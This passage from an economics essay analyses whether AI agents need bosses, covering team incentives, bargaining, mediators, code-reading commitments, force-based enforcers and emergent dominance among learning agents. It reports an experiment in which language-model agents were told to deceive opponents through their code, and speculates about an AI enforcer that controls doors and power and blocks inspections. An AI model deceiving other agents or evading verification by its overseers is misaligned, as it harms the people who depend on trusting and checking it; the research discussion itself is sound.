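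Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic about central ownership. A café whose manager has left is rarely worthless, because headquarters can hire a replacement, who will do the job less well at first. The model also gives no value to cooperation between headquarters and a manager if headquarters can't keep track of that manager's café, but headquarters could leave the manager alone, as Dessein's boss does. With ten cafés, a headquarters that can keep track of five, and an α of a fifth, λ must be above about 2.5 in the original model for central ownership to be better. If the other five managers could carry on as before, the threshold would be about 1.5.

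Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow outwards. If A can copy what D knows, D might be able to copy A's overview of the whole warehouse. They still expect central control to prevail when assets depend heavily on each other. But agents that all have the same facts can also plan without a leader, so the ability to transfer knowledge doesn't by itself determine who should decide.

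Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to remain local even if AI makes all of them. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Unusual cases leave little data for a central system to learn from. Contracts between machines would still have gaps, and fast machines might create new situations as quickly as others learned to handle the old ones. They predict that such cases will account for a shrinking share of the economy as communication and AI improve, but they don't derive this from their model. Better communication also can't remove the delay to Mars.

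Even if centralizing knowledge is efficient, agents may not want to give theirs up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human experts who accept high wages for checking AI systems' work, while the systems record their solutions and make their expertise less valuable. The paper compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose D and E both know the warehouse's quirks, which is worth 5 to each of them as long as A depends on that knowledge. A offers 8 if only one agent lets it record everything, or 4 each if both do. If only one sells, the other's knowledge becomes worthless. Each agent does better by selling, whether or not the other sells, so both sell and get 4 instead of 5.

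D and E could avoid this if they could make a binding agreement not to sell. If D alone had the knowledge, A would have to offer at least 5 for it. D would also want the money up front, because A would no longer need D's consent once it had a copy.

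## Whether contracts and bargaining can replace a boss

D and E lost part of the value of their knowledge because they couldn't commit to refusing together. Agents that could make any binding agreement might not need a boss, since they could settle in advance who does what and who gets paid for it. How much of a boss's role these agreements could replace depends on what the agents can observe about each other.

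### Sharing what a team produces

Suppose D, E, F and G pack orders together, and only their total output is measurable. Each agent chooses an effort *e* at a cost of *e*²/2, and output is the sum of the four efforts. At effort *e*, a little more effort costs about *e* per unit and adds 1 per unit to output, so the best plan is for all four to choose 1. They then produce 4 at a total cost of 2, for a surplus of 2.

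If they share output equally, however, each agent gets only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at an effort of 1/4. The team produces 1 at a total cost of 0.125, and the surplus is 0.875. Larger teams achieve a smaller fraction of their possible surplus. Ten agents with equal shares would have a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

Unequal percentages don't help. If D took everything, D would work at the best level, the others would do nothing, and the surplus would be only 0.5. Holmstrom proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no rule, however complicated, can make efficient work an equilibrium if it always pays out exactly what the team produces.

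*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. Suppose all four agents are working at the best level and one slacks off slightly, so that output falls by 0.01. This saves the agent nearly 0.01 in effort, so its pay has to fall by at least that much to deter it. Nobody knows who slacked off, so the rule has to cut every agent's pay by the same amount, or nearly 0.04 in total. But the team has to pay out everything it produces, so total pay can fall by only 0.01.

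The solution is to let total pay fall by more than output when an agent slacks off. Border describes a scheme in which each agent gets a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are four agents, the bonus is 0.9 and the target is 4. If the others work, an agent that also works keeps 0.4 after its effort cost of 0.5, while an agent that slacks off gets no bonus, so all four work. It is also possible that nobody works, since an agent reaching the target alone would have an effort cost of 8.

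The four can't easily run this scheme alone. If they produced 3.99, they would gain by sharing it rather than throwing it away, and an agent that expected this would slack off. So someone outside the team needs to be entitled to the money. Holmstrom calls this a new role for the principal, the party that employs the team, and suggests that it gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

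The outsider absorbs the team's gains and losses but doesn't have to give orders, and letting it do so might be dangerous. In the example, the outsider keeps 0.4 if the team reaches the target and 3.99 if the team narrowly misses it. If it could command D, it would profit by sending D to the wrong shelf at the last minute. It could also bribe D to slack off, since D would lose only 0.4. The role would suit an agent such as J, the enforcer, provided J stayed out of the packing and couldn't make secret deals with the team.

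Some teams can manage without an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low, can sometimes produce efficient work even though the money stays within the team. The contract relies on the agents' dislike of risk, so it wouldn't work on agents that cared only about their average payoff.

The theorem also assumes that nobody can see individual effort. Software agents could log everything they did, and the team could then pay each one for its own contribution. This would work well for packing orders but less well for redesigning the warehouse, because a log might record how long D spent on the plan but not how much D improved it.

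### Bargaining when each side hides its value

Even when agents can check each other's work, they may not know how much the others value that work. Suppose a packer has the forklift for the next hour and D would like to buy that hour, which is worth *c* to the packer and *v* to D. Each number is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each agent knows only its own. If the forklift changed hands exactly when *v* was higher than *c*, the average gain would be 1/6, counting hours without a trade as zero.

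*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no method of bargaining can achieve this. The theorem assumes that either agent can stay out if it expects to lose, that nobody else contributes money, and that the possible values and costs overlap and vary continuously.

One method of getting honest reports requires an outside subsidy. D pays whatever cost the packer reports, and the packer receives whatever value D reports. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But if *v* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, D pays 0.3 and the packer receives 0.9, so a third party has to supply the other 0.6. The subsidy averages 1/6, which equals the average gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other method could work with a smaller subsidy.

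Without a subsidy, the best possible method lets the agents trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of what is possible. The agents can achieve this with a simple procedure in which both name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if D's is higher. In equilibrium, D offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the packer asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, D offers about 0.48, the packer asks for about 0.52, and they miss a trade worth 0.2.

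As with Raith's daily bargaining, greater intelligence wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that both agents bargain perfectly. It might therefore look like an argument for a boss who could simply order the packer to hand over the forklift. But a boss who knew neither number and always ordered the trade would produce an average gain of 0, since the good trades and the bad ones would cancel out. Never ordering it would also produce 0. The following table compares these results with some alternatives:

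| How they decide | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Boss knows neither number | 0 |
| Boss knows only D's value and orders the trade when it is above 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Fixed price of 1/2, which either agent can refuse | 0.125 |
| Best voluntary bargaining | 0.141 |
| Boss knows both numbers | 0.167 |

A boss has to know something about both agents to do better than the best bargaining. A fixed price, which needs no boss or haggling, captures three quarters of the possible gain. McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

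A boss might also have the power to make agents take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already achieved efficiency without a subsidy, but under schemes in which some agents expect to lose. In the forklift example, the hour could go to whichever agent reports the higher number, while D pays the packer 1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2 whether or not the forklift changes hands. Honesty is then best for both agents, and they share the full 1/6 equally on average. But if D has no use for the forklift that hour, it expects to lose 1/12, so it would rather stay out.

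A boss could forbid D to stay out. D and the packer could also bind themselves by contract before they knew their numbers. Both would sign, because each would expect about 0.083 an hour from the scheme, compared with about 0.070 from the best voluntary bargaining. They would need an enforcer to stop D from backing out on days when it had no use for the forklift, but the enforcer wouldn't have to decide who got the forklift.

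The agents could also change who owns the forklift. In an example in lecture notes from Ohio State University, each agent owns half. Both report what the whole hour is worth to them, and the agent with the higher number buys the other's half for a third of that number. Because neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, the temptation to report a low number as a buyer offsets the temptation to report a high one as a seller. Both therefore report honestly, the forklift always goes to the right agent, and neither expects to lose by taking part.

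Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, apply this kind of reasoning to a wider range of rights and note that it could also cover decision rights within firms. But moving away from outright ownership doesn't always help. They study a rule that lets one agent take an object by paying the other a fixed price. When the price is very close to 0 or 1, bargaining works less well than it would if one of the agents owned the object.

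The problem also shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results showing that trade becomes almost perfectly efficient in large markets. A thousand agents trading hours on a hundred identical forklifts would lose very little. Two agents that can trade only with each other, such as a specialist and the one agent that needs its work, would have the most trouble.

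People seem to run into the same difficulty. *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found that two-person bargaining was significantly less efficient when the participants had private information than when they knew everything. Some of the bargaining also broke down in ways the Coase theorem doesn't predict, so private information may not be the only obstacle.

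*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, by the same researchers, proves that, under certain assumptions, even the most efficient bargaining favours the status quo. The packer in the example keeps the forklift in about 72% of hours but should keep it in only half. The same bias could help preserve the hierarchy. If the nine subordinates offered to buy out A's right to command, and neither side knew what that right was worth to the other, A would sometimes keep it even though the nine would gain more from ending it than A would lose.

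### Promises that only the future enforces

Contracts need an enforcer who can tell whether someone has broken them. Many arrangements at work depend instead on promises that no court could check. Economists call these relational contracts, and they last only if each side gains more from keeping its word than from breaking it.

Suppose A gives D an order, and obeying it would reduce D's payoff today by 5. A's only sanction is to end the relationship, which is worth 1 to D in every later period. D's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts now on receiving 1 in the next period. The relationship's future is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). D does best to obey if this is at least 5, meaning that δ is at least 5/6.

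The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the relationship will end whatever D does. If D values the next period at 95% of this one, and there is a 10% chance that the warehouse will close before then, δ is 0.855 and D obeys. With a 15% chance of closure, δ is about 0.81 and D refuses.

The same reasoning can apply to the boss. In the earlier example based on Simon's model, the employer could gain 1 by ordering a double shift without paying the agreed surcharge. Suppose the worker would then never again let the employer choose the task, and they would return to a fixed task and split its surplus of 3 equally. The employer would earn 1.5 a day instead of 3.25, so it should keep its promise if its discount factor is above about 0.36.

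In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps explained how this can work even when each worker stays only briefly. A firm that outlasts its workers has a reputation to protect, because future workers will hear how it treated earlier ones. If A cheats D and the other eight stop trusting A too, A loses nine relationships over one broken promise. But the others must be able to recognize a broken promise, which is easier with "no double shifts without a surcharge" than with "no unreasonable orders."

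George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy studied promises to delegate in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so a promise not to interfere has no legal force. Suppose being free to choose the shelving plan encourages D to look for better plans, and this is worth 2 a day to A. If A could gain 6 today by overruling D, and D would then stop looking, A should hold back only if its discount factor is at least 3/4. Baker and colleagues also show that a boss's information affects how tempted it is to break its word. An AI boss that could see every detail of D's plan would know exactly when it would gain by overruling D, so D might find its promises harder to believe.

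None of this requires a boss, however. D could do the packer a favour at a loss of 5 for the same reasons it obeys A. But D might deal with A every day and with each of the others much less often. Suppose D meets each of the other nine agents every ninth day and gains 1 from each meeting. If D refuses one agent a favour and only that agent stops dealing with it, D loses 1 every nine days. D would need a discount factor of about 0.98 to do the favour.

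If all nine kept a shared record of D's conduct and stopped dealing with it after a refusal, D would lose 1 every day, and the threshold would fall back to 5/6. A reliable record can give equals as much leverage over each other as a boss they all deal with would have. This supports Wentworth's point about reputation and memory, though the agents would still have to agree on what counts as a refusal. Such a record also won't deter a software agent that its operator deletes after one job, unless the operator has a reputation to protect.

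### Delegating to a mediator

Agents that will meet only once need something other than the future to hold them to their word. Suppose D and E can each share their stock data or withhold it. Sharing costs an agent 1 and is worth 2 to the other. D's payoff comes first:

| | E shares | E withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **D shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like D and E's choice about selling their knowledge to A, so both withhold and each get 1 instead of 2.

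An enforceable contract would solve the problem. D and E could agree that an agent that withholds pays 2 to an agent that shares. D would then get 2 by sharing and 1 by withholding, whatever E does.

A mediator can also solve it, without any payments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of letting agents delegate their decision to a third party whose plan they all know. Here, the mediator shares on behalf of both agents if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator withholds on its behalf. D loses nothing by delegating. If E delegates, D gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If E doesn't delegate, D does as well by delegating as by withholding.

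A mediator could also get the loading bay cleaned. In the earlier example, each agent that cleaned lost 3 points and gave all ten agents 1 point each, so no selfish agent would obey an order to clean. Suppose a mediator will send all ten to clean if all ten delegate, and will otherwise send nobody. Each agent then gets 7 by delegating and 0 by staying out.

Under this plan, however, a single faulty agent can stop the cleaning. If the mediator instead required only nine agents, the tenth could stay out and get 9 while the others got 6. None of those nine would withdraw, because the cleaning would then stop, but every agent would want to be the one that stayed out.

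A mediator has authority in a narrow sense, since it chooses what other agents do and they can't take the decision back afterwards. But it follows a plan that everyone has seen, and each agent decides whether to join. A boss who could order D to clean and punish it for refusing wouldn't need to show anyone a plan or get D's consent. The mediator is closer to a protocol that agents agree to use, so it can't deal with situations that its plan doesn't cover.

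Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four dilemmas of this kind, including the one in the table. With no mechanism to support cooperation, the models consistently acted selfishly. The researchers then added repeated play, reputation, mediators or contracts. In theory, each of these can support any outcome that all the players prefer to the selfish equilibrium. In the tests, contracts and mediators were the most effective, and cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when the models faced different partners.

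The models usually gave self-interest as at least one reason for their choices, which suggests that they cooperated because the mechanism made it worthwhile. In simulated populations where models that earned more became more common, cooperation increased. These results support Wentworth's view that capable agents can cooperate without a boss. However, the experiment supplied the mediators and enforced the contracts, and the models knew everyone's payoffs. Outside the experiment, agents would first have to find a mediator they all trusted, and they might not know what the others wanted.

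### Reading each other's code

Software agents might be able to do without the mediator. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that AI agents could base their actions on each other's source code, which would allow commitments that humans can't make. In Tennenholtz's 2004 model of this idea, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

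The simplest example is a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and withholds otherwise. If D and E both submit this program, each gets 2. If D submits anything else, E's program withholds and D gets at most 1. Both therefore cooperate in a single meeting, without a mediator or enforcer. But if E's programmer added a blank line, the programs would no longer match and both would withhold.

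Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists even though each program's decision depends on the other's.

It is hard to predict how programs like this will behave. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell examined several in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022). One of them cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When two copies of it meet, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The theorem behind this result also explains why two FairBots cooperate. Seeing all of each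 other's code may not be enough for agents to cooperate if they can't easily tell which of their own policies will lead to cooperation.

A less rigorous approach is to have language models predict what another agent's code will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters in this way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

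Such accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose E shares its data whenever it predicts that D's program will share, and its predictions are right 88% of the time. A program that shares earns D an average of 1.76, and one that withholds earns 1.24. Sharing is better for D as long as E is right more than 75% of the time. But the 239 programs in the test came from a public library, and D might write one specifically to mislead E.

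Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs that played against each other. After each of ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some aimed only to maximize their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were told to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents.

The researchers then calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that maximized their score took over. After the first round, the programs read their opponents' code much less and relied more on past behaviour, so some of the cooperation probably came from repeated play rather than open code.

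All these experiments assume that the code an agent shows is the code that will decide its actions. Modern AI agents run on neural networks, whose workings other agents can't simply read. D could hand the decision to a short program that E can read, but E would need to verify that D couldn't override it. This might require trusted hardware or a third party, and the agents would then depend on that third party or on whoever controlled the hardware.

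Readable code can also make bargaining worse. Hadfield and Koh point out that people could give their AI agents whatever preferences would help in a negotiation, and warn that this could start a race that destroys the gains from trade. For example, if D submitted a program that never pays more than 0.1 for the forklift and the packer submitted one that never accepts less than 0.9, both commitments would be credible and no deal would be possible.

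Open code can support very unequal agreements as well as fair ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a general result that almost any feasible outcome of a program game can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. An agent that could secure very little alone might therefore end up with very little. If A controlled the doors, it could submit a program that locked out any agent whose program didn't follow A's orders. D could read that program and see that A was not bluffing, so D might do best to obey.

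## Whether force creates hierarchy even where it is inefficient

If A can lock D out of the warehouse, D may obey even though all ten agents would produce more without a boss. In the discussion of *Three Notions of “Power”*, the commenter tailcalled argues that such threats will stay important however intelligent agents become. Law, defence and taxes each require someone who can punish those who refuse, so they all depend on dominance in tailcalled's sense, the credible ability and willingness to impose costs on particular agents.

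Tailcalled adds that force and bargaining power can be converted into each other. A robber uses a gun to get money, and a rich person can use money to buy a gun. Agents that were good at trading could therefore acquire force, and would have a reason to if their neighbours did.

Wentworth replies that norms and reputation can do some of this, and that a single enforcer of property and contracts needs no ranks beneath it. Tailcalled doubts that such a limited government could survive, because rivals who cared more about dominance would overthrow it.

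Another commenter thinks dominance collapses once it stops being the most efficient method, and argues that slavery ended because paid labour and machines made more economic sense. One reply is that Britain and the northern United States, which gained from higher labour prices, outlawed slavery, and that force keeps it outlawed. Neither side offers much evidence, but both could be right, because inefficiency can give some agents a reason to end an arrangement and they may still need force to do it.

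### How one agent can threaten many

One commenter suggests that an emperor rules by punishing a few people severely, and that this might fail if the average subject were smart enough to coordinate. Suppose each of the other nine agents loses 10 a day by obeying A, and A can impose a loss of 50 on only one of them. An agent that disobeys alone loses 50. If all nine disobey and A picks a victim at random, each expects to lose only about 5.6, so they do better by disobeying together than by obeying.

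But A could announce that it will punish whichever disobedient agent comes first in the alphabet. B would be certain to lose 50 if it disobeyed, so it obeys. C can work out that B will obey, which would make C first, so it obeys too, and so on down to J. The threat of a single punishment is enough to make all nine agents obey because they reason well.

The nine could defeat the threat by agreeing to share B's loss, at about 5.6 each. This requires a binding promise, and it won't work if A can delete B, since B has to survive to be compensated. For the threat to work, A has to be willing to carry out the punishment even if doing so leaves A worse off and the others have already stopped obeying.

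### When order can last without a ruler

Economists use "anarchy" for a situation in which agents can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argued that anarchy can be orderly and stable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it may give way to disorder or to a more organized system such as hierarchy. Hirshleifer's examples include gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition and fights between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush.

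Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out a simplified model of this kind, in which two sides divide their resources between arms and production. If they have *G*₁ and *G*₂ in arms, the first side's chance of winning everything both have produced is

*G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ).

The number *m* measures how decisive fighting is. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent wins about 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 80% if it is 2.

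Suppose D and E each have 100 units of resources and are equally productive. In equilibrium, each spends a fraction *m*/(1 + *m*) of its resources on arms. If *m* is 0.5, that is a third, which leaves about 67 for production. Because they are equally armed, each can expect to end up with 67. If an agent needs 70 to keep running, Hirshleifer's second condition fails, because neither can survive like this for long, even though both would do well if neither armed.

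The problem gets worse with more agents. The same formula implies that if ten such agents all competed for the combined output, each would spend about 82% of its resources on arms.

The first condition matters because Hirshleifer's contestants fight over the resources themselves, so a winner can arm more heavily next time. Suppose D starts with twice as much as E, both always spend the same fraction on arms, and each round of fighting divides all the resources according to the formula. If *m* is 0.5, D's lead shrinks from 2:1 to about 1.4:1, then 1.2:1. If *m* is 2, the lead grows to 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1, leaving E with almost nothing.

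The dividing line is *m* = 1. Below it, the ratio of D's resources to E's settles at

(*f*₁/*f*₂)^(*m*/(1 − *m*)),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the fractions that D and E spend on arms. If D spends 22% and E spends 20%, D ends up with 1.1 times as much as E when *m* is 0.5, but about 2.4 times as much when *m* is 0.9. Near the line, being slightly more warlike pays very well.

This result depends on each side acting as a unit. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds that when group members face a collective action problem, fighting and production can coexist stably even when *m* is above 1. Presumably each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, which limits how hard the group fights. A group of AI copies with one shared goal wouldn't have this problem, so Hirshleifer's result probably describes it better.

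Skaperdas points out that because war is destructive, both sides in an arms race usually do better by dividing the output according to their chances of winning than by fighting. But they have still paid for the arms. They could save that money by agreeing to disarm if someone else could enforce the agreement, which gives them a reason to want a single enforcer.

### What a single enforcer would take

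*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains how an enforcer might arise without anyone's consent. In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily but suppressed bandits, and most of these people apparently preferred him to a roving bandit called White Wolf. A roving bandit takes everything, so people have little reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" who controls all the theft in one place gets more by taking only part of what people produce and protecting them from other thieves.

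Olson also has a different explanation from Wentworth's for why norms fail in large groups. Bands of 50 or 100 people can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, someone who helps to keep order bears the full burden of that effort and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Better memory helps only if remembering who failed to contribute lets the others punish them at little loss to themselves, for example by refusing to trade with them.

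An enforcer that wants only resources will charge moderate taxes, as Wentworth expects, only if the agents respond strongly to taxes or can easily leave. Olson's ruler sets whatever rate collects the most. Suppose J, the enforcer in the warehouse, protects the other nine agents, and they produce 120(1 − *t*) a day at a tax rate of *t*. J collects 19.2 at a rate of 20%, 30 at 50%, and 19.2 again at 80%, so it chooses 50%, and production falls from 120 to 60. If production fell faster as taxes rose, say as 120(1 − *t*)³, J would choose 25%.

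J would also neglect some useful work. At a tax rate of 50%, it gets half of any increase in output, so it will make a repair only if each unit it spends adds at least two units to output. In Olson's example, a ruler who gets a third of any increase stops spending when the last dollar adds three dollars to national income.

A better-informed enforcer might do less damage to production while taking more. If J knew how much each agent could produce, it could charge each a fixed daily fee and lock out those that didn't pay. The agents would keep everything they earned above the fee, so it wouldn't weaken their incentive to work. J could raise the fee until they were barely better off staying than leaving.

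J doesn't have to tell anyone what to do under either system. Olson's argument therefore gives some support to Wentworth's claim that an enforcer needs no ranks beneath it. Human enforcers have needed them, though. Feng, for example, had an army with a chain of command. An AI that controlled the doors and the power supply might manage without subordinates, but an enforcer for a whole economy would probably need many agents to keep watch, and it would have to make them obey unless they shared its goals.

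### Whether the enforcer would keep its promises

A ruler's restraint depends on how long it expects to stay in power. Suppose D owns a forklift worth 100, and J taxes its use at 10 a month. If J expects to lose control of the warehouse within ten months, it gains more by seizing the forklift than by taxing it. Olson writes that a ruler with no reason to care about the future behaves like a roving bandit again.

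J could promise never to seize anything, but no judge could enforce the promise, because J could overrule the judge. Olson thinks subjects therefore never completely trust an autocrat and invest less than they otherwise would. He thinks even hereditary monarchy helps, since kings who care about their heirs plan further ahead.

A software enforcer wouldn't grow old, so it might be more patient than a king, though it could still expect a newer system to replace it. If the other agents could verify its code and be sure that it couldn't change that code, they might also believe promises that they wouldn't believe from a human ruler. However, an enforcer that can block inspections has little reason to allow them.

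According to one comment on Wentworth's essay, how far the hierarchy extends depends on how fully the strongest AI protects weaker agents from each other. If it protects them fully, they can mostly keep to their own affairs, and no further hierarchy forms among them. If it has favourites, or ignores aggression that doesn't threaten it, some of the weaker agents will dominate others, and the pattern will repeat at each level below.

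### Enforcers that can't defeat everyone

The enforcer might not have to be the strongest agent. Zheng's *The Optimal Degree of Centralization* (2016) models two regions that can pillage each other and a centre that helps the victim. The centre gets its power from the regions, which become less productive as they give power up. Zheng finds that some centralization is better than none if power adds little to a region's output and does little to make its efforts more productive. This result concerns what is best for society as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether the centre would be content with its share.

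Suppose D has a strength of 6, E has 4 and J has 3, and the stronger side always wins. If D attacks E, J can help E, and together they win by 7 to 6. J alone can't rob either of them, but it could join D in robbing E, and the two would win by 9 to 4.

J might refuse because, with E gone, D could turn on J and beat it by 6 to 3. E has the same reason not to join D against J, and J has the same reason not to join E against D. All three survive because no two of them can trust each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) use this kind of reasoning in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* to work out which ruling groups last, and conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

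Even the strongest agent can be thrown out. If F arrives with a strength of 12, nobody will join it, because F could then defeat its allies. D, E and J have a combined strength of 13, so they can throw F out and still keep each other in check. But if F had a strength of 14, it could defeat all three together, and this reasoning would no longer show that F can be restrained.

The result also depends on the number of agents. If ten agents have nearly equal strength, seven can safely push out the other three. A group of six would break up, because its three strongest members could remove the rest and then hold each other in check. A group of seven lasts, because any faction strong enough to take over would have four to six members and would break up in turn. Force then puts seven agents in power over three without creating a chain of command among the seven.

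Better coordination could upset this balance. If D could make a binding promise never to attack J, the two could rob E and share the proceeds. Credible promises would help agents escape from a boss, but they could also help a few agents rule the rest. Limited government may therefore depend on whether everyone can make such promises or only some.

Olson reaches a similar view from history. He thinks democracy is most likely to emerge when those who overthrow a ruler are too evenly matched for any of them to take over. After the English civil wars, no group could defeat all the others, and in 1689 the victors accepted a parliament, independent courts and a bill of rights. He adds that the rival groups have to be mixed together, because if each has its own territory, the result may be several small autocracies.

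### Whether governments bent on dominance grow weaker

Tailcalled argues that limited governments will be overthrown, which assumes that governments more focused on dominance are stronger. Wentworth thinks this assumption is basically false in the long run. He says autocracies may build up their armies quickly but can't compete industrially with market economies, which can turn their wealth into military strength with moderate time and investment. Tailcalled replies that the United States has deliberately kept militarized rivals down since the world war, so their weakness is partly a result of dominance. Tailcalled also considers Western states quite dominance-oriented, since they use force to collect high taxes and enforce many regulations.

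Olson's evidence mostly favours Wentworth. He cites Lake's 1992 finding that democracies have been about twice as likely as dictatorships to win wars. He also observes that the countries with the best economic performance over several generations are all stable democracies, while rapid growth under a dictator lasts one or two rulers at most. But by his account, most people lived under autocracy from the start of settled agriculture until about the French Revolution, so any disadvantage took a long time to show.

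More recent figures are less favourable to Wentworth. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) reports that the share of countries that are not democracies has stabilized after falling steeply some thirty years ago, and that these countries' share of world GDP has been rising. Egorov and Sonin also think authoritarian institutions might help growth at some stages of development and become a major obstacle at others. The rising share of GDP counts against the claim that autocracies can't compete, though it doesn't show that autocracy causes growth.

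In theory, being more productive can even make an agent militarily weaker. Suppose D and E have 100 units of resources each, D is four times as productive, and *m* is 1. Each unit D puts into arms would otherwise have produced four units of goods, compared with one for E. In Skaperdas's model, D therefore puts about 42 units into arms and E about 83. Together they produce 250 units of goods, of which E can expect two thirds, or 167. Without any threat of force, D would have produced 400 and E 100.

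Skaperdas gives the example of the less productive peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer states, from the Roman empires to China. But he warns against taking the result literally, because it can fail under other assumptions about production, and greater resources bring greater power in many versions of the model. In practice, more productive states are sometimes also more powerful.

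A state that grows faster but spends a smaller share of its output on arms may take decades to match a rival's military spending. Suppose two states start with economies of the same size. The first grows by 1% a year and spends 20% of its output on arms, while the second grows by 3% and spends 5%. The second takes about 71 years to match the first's military spending. It can catch up much sooner by spending a larger share when it sees a threat, but only if it has time to react. If fighting is decisive, an early attack could end the contest before the difference in growth has any effect.

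None of this evidence tests whether hierarchy itself makes a group weaker. The democracies that won wars had armies with chains of command, and they collected taxes by force. Their record suggests that limits on rulers are compatible with military strength, which lends some support to the single-enforcer view, but it doesn't suggest that an army without officers would win.

### Dominance rankings among learning agents

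Wentworth attributes much of human hierarchy to an instinct for dominance, but learning agents without such an instinct can develop rankings too. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 groups of six agents on a version of the hawk-dove game. Each agent was a separate neural network that learned by trial and error to raise its own score. It met a random opponent each time and observed only which agent it was facing.

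An agent that played hawk against a dove scored 5, and the dove scored −2. Two doves scored 0 each, and two hawks scored −10 each. The agents learned to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others, until nearly every pair had a settled winner. The agents' ranks were arbitrary. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, most of which appeared only once.

Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle like the triangles that Schjelderup-Ebbe found among chickens. If independent coin tosses had settled each pair's relationship, each hierarchy would have had about a 98% chance of containing a cycle. The rarity of cycles suggests that what an agent learned from one opponent affected how it treated the others, as biologists have found in animals.

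The rankings also lasted longer than the agents that created them. When Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents into a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80% of the original relationships among themselves. A low-ranked agent that played hawk usually met another hawk and lost 10, so each agent punished those below it without being told to.

These results show that rankings can arise without instinct or differences in strength. They are less of a problem for Wentworth's view that ranking is a simple method for agents of low ability. The agents could not flip a shared coin, talk or trade, so they could base a convention only on the opponent's identity. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for the agents to recognize each other, the rankings weakened. If a shared coin flip had decided who played hawk, each agent could have averaged 1.5, whereas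 the lowest-ranked agent in a strict hierarchy scored −2 every time.

Later experiments have given language models more options, including the contracts and mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' work. Rachum and colleagues suggest that language-model agents trained to maintain social relationships might still develop hierarchies like those of animals. They also regard the human chain of command as an extension of dominance behaviour to groups too large for anyone to comprehend. But their own agents learned only when to back down, and none learned to give or take orders.

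## Whether better coordination favours markets or large organisations

Even without force, agents may do more or less of their work under a boss as other ways of coordinating become cheaper. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has transaction costs. A firm does work internally when directing it costs less than buying it from outside. The costs of directing work rise as the firm grows, so the firm stops growing when organizing one more task inside would cost as much as buying it.

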